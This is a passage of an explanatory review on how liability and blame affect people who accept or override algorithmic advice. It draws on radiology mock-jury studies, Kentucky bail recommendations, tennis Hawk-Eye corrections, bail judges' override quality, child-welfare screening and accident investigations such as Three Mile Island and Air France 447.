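In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent when they were told that half of the AI's flags were false. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, telling participants about its 1 percent false omission rate reduced the share from 50.0 to 34.0 percent. The false omission rate had a smaller effect in the cancer case, where 56.4 percent still sided with the family. With roughly 130 people in each group, that smaller reduction could have been due to chance.

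In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the result for false flags better than the result for missed cases, because an AI that is wrong about only 1 percent of the patients it clears sounds very reliable. A better explanation for the second result may be that participants thought a bleed missed by such a reliable system must be hard to find, so a competent radiologist could have missed it too.

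Jurors may also give these numbers the wrong weight. In the example, about 5 percent of all patients have a bleed, and a flag raises the chance to 50 percent. That is a strong reason to look again before anyone gives the patient a blood thinner, but a false discovery rate of 50 percent sounds like a good reason to ignore the flag. Similarly, a juror might take the false omission rate to mean that the AI misses 1 percent of bleeds, when it misses 2 out of 12, or 17 percent.

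The false discovery rate also depends on how common bleeds are among the patients. If the same AI examined 200 people, half of whom had a bleed, it would flag about 83 of the 100 bleeds and about 5 of the 100 patients without one, so its false discovery rate would be only about 6 percent. A lawyer for the radiologist could therefore make the AI look less trustworthy by quoting its rate from a hospital where bleeds are rare. Bernstein's group tested only rates that seem to favour the radiologist. If an AI's flags are nearly always right, the patient's lawyer might want to tell the jury the rate instead.

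### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

The same group next tested whether a radiologist's working routine affects blame. Their experiment appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, and AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor plans to give t-PA and orders a scan to rule out a brain bleed, which the drug can make worse. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

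In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 142 of the 282 participants read that a radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The other 140 read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. In the single-reading group, 106 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 (52.9 percent) in the two-reading group.

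The error and the injury were identical. With two readings, the share was close to the 56.3 percent for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so the extra reading seems to have removed most or all of the penalty for disagreeing. But this comparison uses two separate samples, so it is less reliable than the comparison between the two groups within the new experiment.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers did not investigate why the second reading helped. Participants may have respected the radiologist's independent judgement, or simply rewarded the extra effort. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but both times after seeing the AI's result, would help separate these explanations. If effort explains the benefit, a hospital could get it without changing when the AI's result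 appears.

In this story the second reading did nothing for the patient. It may prevent mistakes in other cases, because a radiologist who has already formed a view can compare it with the AI's result. But that first view could become evidence against the radiologist. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says his group has found that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone. If a radiologist correctly suspects a bleed, then drops the idea because the AI detects nothing, a lawyer could see exactly what happened from the two recorded readings. The experiment did not include such a case. Reading twice also takes longer, and Bernstein thinks each practice has to weigh the time against the reduction in legal risk.

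### Whether blame discourages disagreement with AI

Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, believes radiologists have strong incentives not to disagree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. He thinks this harms patients, who go through unnecessary tests and worry about the results.

The mock-jury experiments support only part of this argument, because they show how potential jurors react but did not study radiologists. For Baird to be right, radiologists would also have to expect the penalty and change their decisions because of it.

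*Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* reports that physicians interviewed about AI in psychiatry were wary of the legal risk if their own assessment differed from an AI's recommendation. One gave the example of a suicide risk tool that flags a patient whom the doctor then interviews.

The best evidence that such fears change decisions comes from accounting. In *The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance*, Gomaa, Hunton and Rose (2008) gave 118 audit practitioners a deliberately unrealistic recommendation from a decision aid, a tool that helps auditors reach a judgement. The practitioners relied on the recommendation more when the risk of a lawsuit was high. Those who relied on it heavily tended to have little confidence in their final decision, but thought that using the aid would help them defend it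 in court. Radiologists may well behave similarly, though they can examine the scan directly and may find it easier to dismiss a result that looks absurd.

The experiments also give radiologists a reason to avoid overriding the AI, but mainly when the override would reduce caution. Radiologists risk extra blame for clearing a scan that the AI has flagged. If they order further tests on a scan that the AI has cleared, a mistake will probably result in an unnecessary test, which seldom leads to a lawsuit. Bail judges have a similar incentive.

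In the brain bleed case, the AI's flag raised the share of participants siding with the patient by about 30 percent, from 56.3 to 72.9 percent. To see how many decisions this might change, suppose a radiologist orders a follow-up scan whenever the expected cost of missing a bleed exceeds the cost of the scan. If a missed bleed costs the radiologist 100 units and a scan costs 2, they order a scan when the chance of a bleed is above 2 percent. If the flag raises the cost of a missed bleed by the same 30 percent, to 130 units, the threshold falls to about 1.5 percent. The added legal risk then leads to a scan only for patients whose chance of a bleed is between about 1.5 and 2 percent.

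That calculation probably understates the effect. A flag in the medical record may lead a patient to sue or a lawyer to take the case. Vignettes start with a lawsuit under way, so they can't measure this.

### Auditors, tax preparers and physicians

Long before radiologists used AI, researchers tested whether decision aids protect auditors from liability. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, asked American judges to assess an auditor's liability after an audit failed to uncover an error in a company's accounts. They expected full use of a decision aid to reduce the auditor's liability and incomplete use to increase it. Judges did increase liability when the auditor had not used the aid fully, but they did not reduce it when the aid had also missed the error. Bernstein's group later found a similar pattern with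 mock jurors.

Other accounting experiments found that following a decision aid gives some protection from liability. In *The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability*, Jordan Lowe, Philip Reckers and Stacey Whitecotton (2002) reported that this protection depended on the quality of the aid. Mock jurors were more lenient towards auditors who relied on a highly reliable aid, and harsher towards auditors who overrode one. In *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, Rufus gave 226 people qualified for jury service a case against a tax preparer, and found that following an aid's recommendation reduced liability whether or not the aid was reliable.

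These studies differ in who made the judgement, which profession was judged and how good the aid was, so the cause of their disagreement is hard to isolate. Judges may be less willing than laypeople to accept a tool's advice as an excuse. The reliability result, however, fits how Bernstein's participants responded when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false. In both experiments, people judged an override more harshly when they had more reason to trust the system.

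Mark Pezzo and Stephanie Pezzo found in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors* (2006) that whether a computer aid helps or hurts a physician after a mistake depends on what the physician did with it. Physicians who defied an aid that turned out to be right were judged more harshly. Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow found in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007) that people thought less of the diagnostic ability of a physician who used such an aid than of one who did not. A doctor who follows a system may therefore be safer in court but look less skilled to patients.

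### Drivers who share control with a car

In most of the medical vignettes, participants judge only the doctor. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked people to judge the machine too. In its stories, a car with two drivers hits and kills a pedestrian. The main driver steers, and the secondary driver monitors the road and can override the main driver. Each driver is either a human or the car's software, depending on the version.

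In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian, so the override was the only mistake. Participants blamed whoever had overridden about equally, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. Participants then blamed the human more than the machine.

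Their second study is the most useful for comparing overrides with failures to override. It analyzed 382 participants for each kind of mistake, combined their ratings of blame and causal responsibility on a 100-point scale, and treated the car and its manufacturer as one party. Its estimates imply the following averages for a car that drives itself under human supervision.

| What the human supervisor did | Human | Car and manufacturer |
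|---|---|---|
| Wrongly overrode a correct car | 83 | 22 |
| Failed to override a mistaken car | 70 | 60 |

Not intervening reduced the blame on the supervisor by only about 13 points. People still held the supervisor more responsible than the car, even though the car had been driving. When a fully autonomous car made the same mistake, the car and its manufacturer received about 76 points of blame, compared with 60 when a human supervisor failed to intervene. This is close to an experimental measurement of a moral crumple zone, because the human absorbed blame that would otherwise have reached the manufacturer.

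Awad and colleagues found that participants rated the human and machine drivers about equally competent, so the extra blame for the human did not come from thinking the human more competent and therefore expecting more. The difference in blame disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one person and hitting five. The extra blame for humans may therefore depend on the mistake being obvious.

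Drivers who fail to correct a machine seem to get less sympathy than doctors who accept a machine's advice. This may be because anyone can imagine braking for a pedestrian, but few people know the right dose of a chemotherapy drug. If so, overseers should expect more blame for missing an error that looks obvious to an outsider, even if it was hard to notice after hours of uneventful monitoring. The vignettes don't convey what those hours are like. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will put too little pressure on manufacturers, and suggest that national safety rules may work better than lawsuits.

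### What the vignettes leave out

*Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, a dissertation on lawsuits against auditors, distinguishes two ways that knowing a decision ended badly can change how people judge it. In a *hindsight effect*, people overestimate how likely the bad outcome was. In an *outcome effect*, they think less of the decision maker because the outcome was bad. The dissertation proposes that hindsight effects help cause outcome effects. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors’ evaluations* (Jordan Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviews earlier research and describes outcome effects as robust in cases against auditors. Once jurors know that a patient had a bleed, the AI's flag can look like an obvious warning, regardless of its false discovery rate.

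Successful overrides rarely appear in these experiments. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, half of them falsely, and a radiologist correctly dismisses 45 of the false flags and wrongly dismisses 2 of the real ones. Of the 47 overrides, 45 were right, but a jury would hear about one of the 2 that were wrong. None of the mock-jury experiments on radiologists told participants about the defendant's record of overriding the AI. If a court admitted such evidence, it might reduce blame at least as much as evidence of the AI's error rate did.

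Real jurors also hear from experts. Tobia and colleagues note that each side would normally call its own, one in favour of taking the AI's advice and the other against. An expert could change the verdict by explaining how often careful radiologists dismiss flags, or by pointing to the bleed on the scan. Participants in the double-reading experiment received only a short explanation of a radiologist's duty of care and never saw the images.

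Participants in these experiments answered alone, whereas juries deliberate, which could widen a difference in individual opinion. If twelve jurors resembled the double-reading participants and voted before any discussion, a majority would side with the patient about 94 percent of the time after a single reading and 47 percent of the time after two. These figures don't predict verdicts, because jurors can persuade each other and courts have different rules on jury size and unanimity.

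Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments can still affect settlement amounts, because each side considers what a jury would probably do. For a claim worth $1 million, raising the defendant's chance of losing from 53 to 75 percent adds $220,000 to the expected payment. But hospitals and insurers also consider legal costs, publicity and the strength of the medical evidence.

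Few actual cases are available to check these predictions. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

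## Court and agency records of overrides

Court records are better evidence than mock-jury experiments on whether the prospect of blame changes what overseers decide, because the judges' own reputations were at risk. Albright compared Kentucky bail decisions made when judges could learn only a defendant's risk level with decisions made when they also received a recommendation.

### The Kentucky bail recommendations

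House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright describes her data as about 131,000 initial bail decisions by district judges between March 2011 and June 2013, although the table of her main estimates lists 142,466. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because a resulting change in the mix of defendants could have been mistaken for a change in how judges decided.

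One of her two research designs, *difference-in-differences*, compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. Here she used high-risk defendants to estimate what would have happened to low- and moderate-risk defendants without a recommendation. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. After the law, that share rose by about 16 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of roughly half. The share rose at every risk score from 0 to 13.

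High-risk defendants differ from the others in many ways, so Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff. A defendant with 13 points is nearly the same risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation to release. The two groups were still not fully comparable, because the officer called one "moderate" risk and the other "high", and defendants just above the cutoff were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the old gap in bail decisions from the new one, a method called *difference-in-discontinuities*.

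Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect is the difference, 6.2 percentage points. This is an increase of about 40 percent over the rate for defendants with a score of 14, of whom 16 percent avoided money bail.

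The law also required judges to consider the risk level. Some may have ignored it before and become more lenient because of the level, not the recommendation. To estimate how common this was, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The "low" label raised the share of defendants without money bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label had the same effect on every judge who used it, judges were using it in about 80 percent of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20 percent lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

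As a further check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges did not need a label to see that these people were low risk, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

The main weakness of both designs is that they have less than three months of data from before the law, because Kentucky had changed its scoring in March 2011. This makes it hard to check that the groups had been following the same trend, and it makes the 6.5-point gap imprecise. But a coincidence is unlikely, because decisions changed abruptly in June for the defendants the recommendation covered and hardly changed for the rest.

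### How cover changes the judge's threshold

Albright tested whether a recommendation influences judges by informing them about risk or by making a visible mistake less damaging to them. Kentucky's recommendation rested on risk levels that judges could already learn, so it should have had no effect if it only informed them. Judges instead became more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants, as the second theory predicts.

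Dividing both sides of the rule in her cost model by the cost of a visible error gives the level of risk above which a judge demands money:

(chance that money bail leads to detention × cost to the judge of detention) / cost to the judge of a visible error.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge gives detention a weight of 2 and a visible error a weight of 10. The threshold is then 0.5 × 2 / 10, or 10 percent. The table shows how the threshold changes if following advice halves the weight of an error and if defying advice doubles it.

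| Advice to the judge | Cost of a visible error after release | Judge demands money above a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% |
| Release without money bail | 5 | 20% |
| Demand money bail | 20 | 5% |

A defendant with a 15 percent risk has to pay money bail if the legislature has given no advice, but not if it has recommended release. A defendant with a 7 percent risk has to pay only if the legislature has recommended money bail.

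Kentucky's records can show only the effect of recommending release. The law never recommended money bail, so no judge there could defy a recommendation to set it. Anecdotes and mock jurors' harsher reactions to failed overrides support the idea that people face worse consequences for an error when they have defied a recommendation, but this study provides no evidence for it.

The increase at every score suggests that the real judges differed in how much risk they would accept, or knew things about defendants that the score did not reflect. If they had all used the same threshold and judged risk by the score alone, the law would have changed decisions only for defendants with scores between the old threshold and the new one.

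### Other explanations for the Kentucky results

Albright told Lisa Camner McKay for *Who decides?* (2025) that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". There are signs that judges use the law to shift blame. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

Her records don't measure blame, however, or show which judges received complaints or lost elections, or expected to. The law might instead have convinced judges that jailing people before trial was more harmful than they had thought. In the model, the threshold depends on the ratio between the two costs, so doubling the cost of detention from 2 to 4 raises it from 10 to 20 percent, as does halving the cost of an error. McKay describes a Kentucky defendant, Keith White, who could not pay bail of $7,500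 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A judge who began to give more weight to cases like White's would leave the same pattern in the data as a judge who felt safer from criticism.

Judges might also have followed the recommendation because they regarded the legislature as a legitimate authority in Raz's sense, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason for disagreeing on a call that lasted a few minutes. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines which found that miscalculated recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed. Those judges could have been trying to protect themselves from blame, but they could equally have trusted a number they had no reason to doubt.

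Megan Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky law first, reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that it only slightly increased the number of people released, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. The small increase doesn't contradict Albright, because many defendants who owe money bail pay it and go free anyway. The drift is harder to reconcile with the idea that judges used the recommendation as cover, since they could still have put some of the blame on it. It looks more like brief compliance with a new law, though judges may have come to doubt that the recommendation would protect them.

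Cover is therefore a credible but unproven explanation of the Kentucky results. Studying judges about to retire would be a useful test, because they have less reputation to protect. If cover explains the results, the recommendation should affect these judges less.

### Copying others to protect a reputation

Agreement can protect a decision maker even if nobody else takes the blame. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein modeled this in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and neither the managers nor their employers know which. Able managers receive useful information about an investment, which tends to be the same for all of them, while the rest receive noise. Employers therefore take agreement as a sign of ability. As a result, a manager who decides second may copy the first even when his own information points the other way, which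 economists call *reputational herding*.

An invented example shows the second manager's incentive to agree with the first. Half of all managers are able, and able managers all see the same forecast, which is right 80 percent of the time. The rest do no better than a coin toss. Two managers each follow their own information. If both are wrong, the chance that the second is able is about 46 percent, compared with about 13 percent if only he is wrong. Agreement helps him even when he is right, since the chance that he is able is 65 percent if both are right and 53 percent if only he is.

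An overseer who receives a recommendation from a respected system is in much the same position as the second manager if the public expects good judges and good algorithms to reach the same conclusions. Both this theory and Albright's imply that overseers will sometimes hold back the private knowledge that makes overrides worthwhile. But where people admire independent judgement, concern for reputation can favour overriding. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see that they relied on it.

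### Tennis umpires and public correction

Almog and colleagues studied what happens when a machine can publicly overrule a person. Professional tennis began using the Hawk-Eye camera system to review officials' calls in 2006. Officials still call each ball in or out without seeing the system's result, but a player can challenge the call. A screen then shows the whole stadium where the ball landed, and the call changes if the official was wrong.

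Research on tennis officiating avoids the missing outcomes that trouble research on bail, because Hawk-Eye locates the ball to within 3.6 millimetres on average. Hawk-Eye had recorded matches at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches from before challenges were introduced with 589 from after. They reconstructed the officials' original calls from the ball positions, the points and the record of challenges.

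Correcting a wrong "in" call normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire must then decide whether to award the point or replay it, which the players can also dispute.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more close balls in, which shifted their mistakes towards the kind that was less awkward to correct. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 percent. For balls up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by an estimated 4.1 points.

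The officials remained careful once the machine could correct them. Their error rate on balls landing within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower than before, a difference that could be chance, but on the closest serves it rose by 7.3 percentage points.

The shift towards "in" calls is less certain than it appears from these figures. The overall pattern near the line is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 4.1-point fall on its own could be. When the researchers included only tournaments they observed both with and without challenges, the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

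Officials' behaviour within matches provides some further support. After a public correction, their close calls shifted away from the kind of mistake they had just made, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call. Officials may have wanted to avoid embarrassment, or they may have been learning from the corrections. Before challenges began, they called only about 43 percent of the closest balls in, compared with 49 percent afterwards. If about half of those balls were in, officials had been biased towards calling balls out, and the corrections were teaching them about that bias. Almog and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

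Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Per 100 calls within 100 millimetres of the line, wrong "out" calls fell from 8.3 to 6.3 and wrong "in" calls rose from 5.6 to 6.2, before any corrections. Total mistakes fell, but an institution that considered a wrong "in" call much worse than a wrong "out" call could be worse off than if its officials had ignored the threat of correction. A hospital that audits only the alerts its nurses override could cause a similar shift, with fewer mistaken overrides and more mistaken acceptances.

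### A tool that Pennsylvania judges ignored

Advice can protect judges from blame or expose them to it only if someone might later ask whether they followed it. Most judges in Pennsylvania, where courts began using a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020, seem to have had little reason to expect that question. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges from five counties. Only two said they regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it changing a decision.

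The instrument scores a defendant from 0 to 18 using facts such as age and earlier convictions. It does not show the judge the score or recommend a sentence. If the defendant is at low or high risk, the words "Additional Information" appear on a form, which means the judge should consider ordering a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise, "NA" appears. An earlier version gave judges much more detail, which the state's sentencing commission removed after years of public criticism.

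Judges most often told Pruss that the instrument was not useful. They already had habits about when to order reports, and in some counties the reports added little to what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Other judges did not know where the recommendation appeared. One, who did not believe that the county used such a tool, telephoned a supervisor during the interview.

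About half of the judges objected that a formula ignored the defendant's humanity, and one said he or she had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But several who disliked this instrument supported other risk tools, so Pruss attributes the judges' behaviour mainly to how the courts had designed and introduced this one. The sample was small, and 71 of the 86 judges she approached did not take part. The participants were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, which makes their neglect of this one more striking. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

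In Kentucky, by contrast, an officer told the judge the recommendation directly. The recommendation concerned the decision itself, and the judge had to say something to depart from it. These differences may explain why only one of the two recommendations changed decisions, although the states also differ in many other ways.

Pennsylvania's experience also makes override rates harder to interpret. In court records, a judge who never noticed a recommendation looks the same as one who read it and disagreed, so a high override rate may reflect a badly designed form rather than independent judgement.

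### How good bail judges' overrides are

If fear of blame discourages overrides, the harm depends on how good those overrides would have been. Angelova and colleagues measured the quality of judges' overrides of an algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using decisions from October 2016 to March 2020. Release rates fell sharply at the score where the algorithm's recommendation changed from release to detention, which shows that the judges paid attention to it.

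A judge may override an algorithm's recommendation because she accepts more or less risk than its designers, or because she disagrees about which defendants are dangerous. The first is a policy choice rather than a prediction error, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. In a hypothetical example, a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 70 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 11 such cases, the judge's choices led to two more cases of misconduct with the same number of releases.

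The algorithm's 70 would include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the decisions of other judges. The court assigned defendants to judges roughly at random, so each judge saw a similar mix. For example, if judges who release 80 percent of defendants below a certain score see misconduct in 12 percent of those released, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 13 percent, extending the line suggests a rate of 14 percent when everyone below that score is released. The researchers repeated this for many scores to match every judge's release rate. Their results depend on the line continuing unchanged beyond the most lenient judges, but the results held up when the researchers extended it by other methods.

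On average, the misconduct rate among people released was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override.

These percentages are shares of judges, not of overrides. A judge in the weaker group may have made many good overrides but even more bad ones. The results also don't show that the algorithm was right whenever it disagreed with one of these judges.

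The skilled judges overrode about as often as the others, for defendants with similar scores and records. To see what else the judges were using, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the information the algorithm had. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so they must have been adding something useful that it lacked. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that whatever they added was mostly noise.

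In a survey that the NBER summarises, the skilled judges said they put more weight on factors like drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The other judges appeared to put more weight on demographic factors, including race. Skilled judges were more likely to attach conditions such as treatment or counselling to release, while the others were more likely to set money bail.

Less skilled judges also reacted more strongly to alarming cases. After one of them heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, that judge's release rate for other, unrelated defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. Skilled judges hardly reacted. Angelova and colleagues regard the fall as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright suggests that it could also reflect fear of blame, if such crimes lead to more public scrutiny of lenient decisions.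 If so, skilled judges may have differed partly because they worried less about criticism.

A court could not easily identify its skilled judges in advance. They were similar to the other judges in age and other demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A judge's past decisions are a better guide, but one disastrous release is almost no evidence of a judge's skill. Evaluating past decisions requires many cases and the kind of statistical correction that Angelova and colleagues had to develop.

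Other studies that Angelova and colleagues review give mixed evidence on whether overrides are justified. Managers who more often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't apply.

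Accuracy is also not always the right standard. Bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the comparison with an algorithm fair, but sentencing has other aims. Pruss describes a Virginia tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but judges systematically departed from it and prevented some of that harm. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think his age is a reason for mercy.

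Discretion can be unfair as well as merciful. Pruss cites research showing that judges in Virginia sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, and that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Angelova and colleagues found that the less skilled judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, so a concern for racial equality can't explain their poor results.

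### Child-welfare screeners and miscalculated scores

Overseers have a better chance of catching an error when they can see the facts that the system got wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who answer a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For each report, a worker decides whether to *screen in* the case (send it for investigation) or screen it out. A tool scores the chance of another report and the chance that the county will later place a child outside the home. The worker sees the highest of these scores across all the children in the report. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool recommends investigation and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the case out.

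For a time, the tool miscalculated some of the inputs to its scores, so researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers were more likely to override a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the errors concerned families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and hotline workers could look up the correct history in the county's records. They could also use what the caller had told them. Most participants in the automation experiments could check the system too, but they were doing other tasks at the same time or had little experience of the work. The hotline workers were professionals whose main task was to assess each report.

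This result is compatible with the poor performance of most bail judges. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether workers responded to calculation errors, whereas Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges' overrides led to better outcomes. Workers can respond to errors even if most of their overrides reject correctly calculated scores. For example, if the tool miscalculated 50 of 1,000 scores, and workers overrode 40 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest, they would be twice as likely to override a miscalculated score, but 190 of their 210 overrides would reject correctly calculated ones. Some of those 190 might still be good decisions, because a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a particular child.

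Requiring approval for an override adds effort and may discourage a worker who has doubts but can't prove them. A second person has also agreed to the override before anyone knows the outcome, so the worker is less likely to face the blame alone if a child comes to harm. The study did not compare otherwise similar cases with and without the approval rule, so it can't show whether the rule discouraged good overrides or made workers more willing to attempt them.

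## Accident investigations and the blaming of operators

People assign responsibility for an accident in hindsight, and they often start with whoever was at the controls. Elish argues that this turns operators into moral crumple zones. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who is made to look like the faulty part.

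Her two main cases are the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. She took the events from existing histories and official reports and compared them with what the American press told the public.

### Three Mile Island

A reactor core stays safe only while circulating water carries away its heat. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe at the Pennsylvania plant accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. A relief valve opened to let out pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained away through it. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier.

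The operators had no gauge that showed how much water covered the core, so they had to infer it from the level in a connected tank, which stayed full while the core was losing water. A light on the panel led them to believe that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

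Two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* put "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error" on its front page. In a 1999 documentary, a journalist said the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone. Elish doesn't dispute that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects to treating those actions in isolation from the control room's design, the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the blocked pipe, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance.

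The official inquiry was closer to Elish's view than the headlines were. President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures", which Elish quotes as an example of blaming the operators. But the commission explained that it also meant failures by the companies and agencies that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants. It found that a similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 and that operators there had also cut back the emergency water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had then urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions, but none had reached Three Mile Island by the time of the accident.

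### Air France 447

Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. On an A330, computers interpret the pilots' control movements and normally block any that would cause a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. This protection lapses when the computers lose data they need.

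Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection lapsed. One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up, which caused a stall. Pilots are trained to correct a stall by pushing the nose down. Each pilot had a separate control stick and could not feel what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

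The stall warning became misleading. The angle at which the wings met the air should have been about 3 degrees, but it eventually reached 41. The computer treated such an extreme reading as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but whenever a pilot did so, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water about four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

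France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, found in its 2012 final report that the crew's responses to the frozen tubes led to the crash, but it also identified faults in training and in the aircraft's feedback to its pilots. For example, guidance bars on the pilots' displays may at times have led them to keep the nose up. Airbus already knew that this type of tube could ice over, and airlines had started to replace it, but Air France had not yet replaced the tubes on this aircraft. American coverage focused on the pilots. A CNN story that Elish examined mentioned the replacement programme only in its second half.

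Elish argues that aviation rules helped produce this result. Regulators certify an autopilot on its own, not in combination with a pilot, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover ends in disaster, the autopilot has therefore met its standard, and only the pilot can be said to have failed. Yet automation can make pilots worse at handovers. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they monitored systems more than they flew by hand.

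Elish does not think that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. The press blamed the Therac-25 overdoses on a computer malfunction. By the time reporters learned of the overdoses, months of inquiries had already placed the fault with the manufacturer, and the operators could not have detected the overdoses from the machine. She expects operators to attract more blame immediately after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have learned much.

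### Whether the operators could have done better

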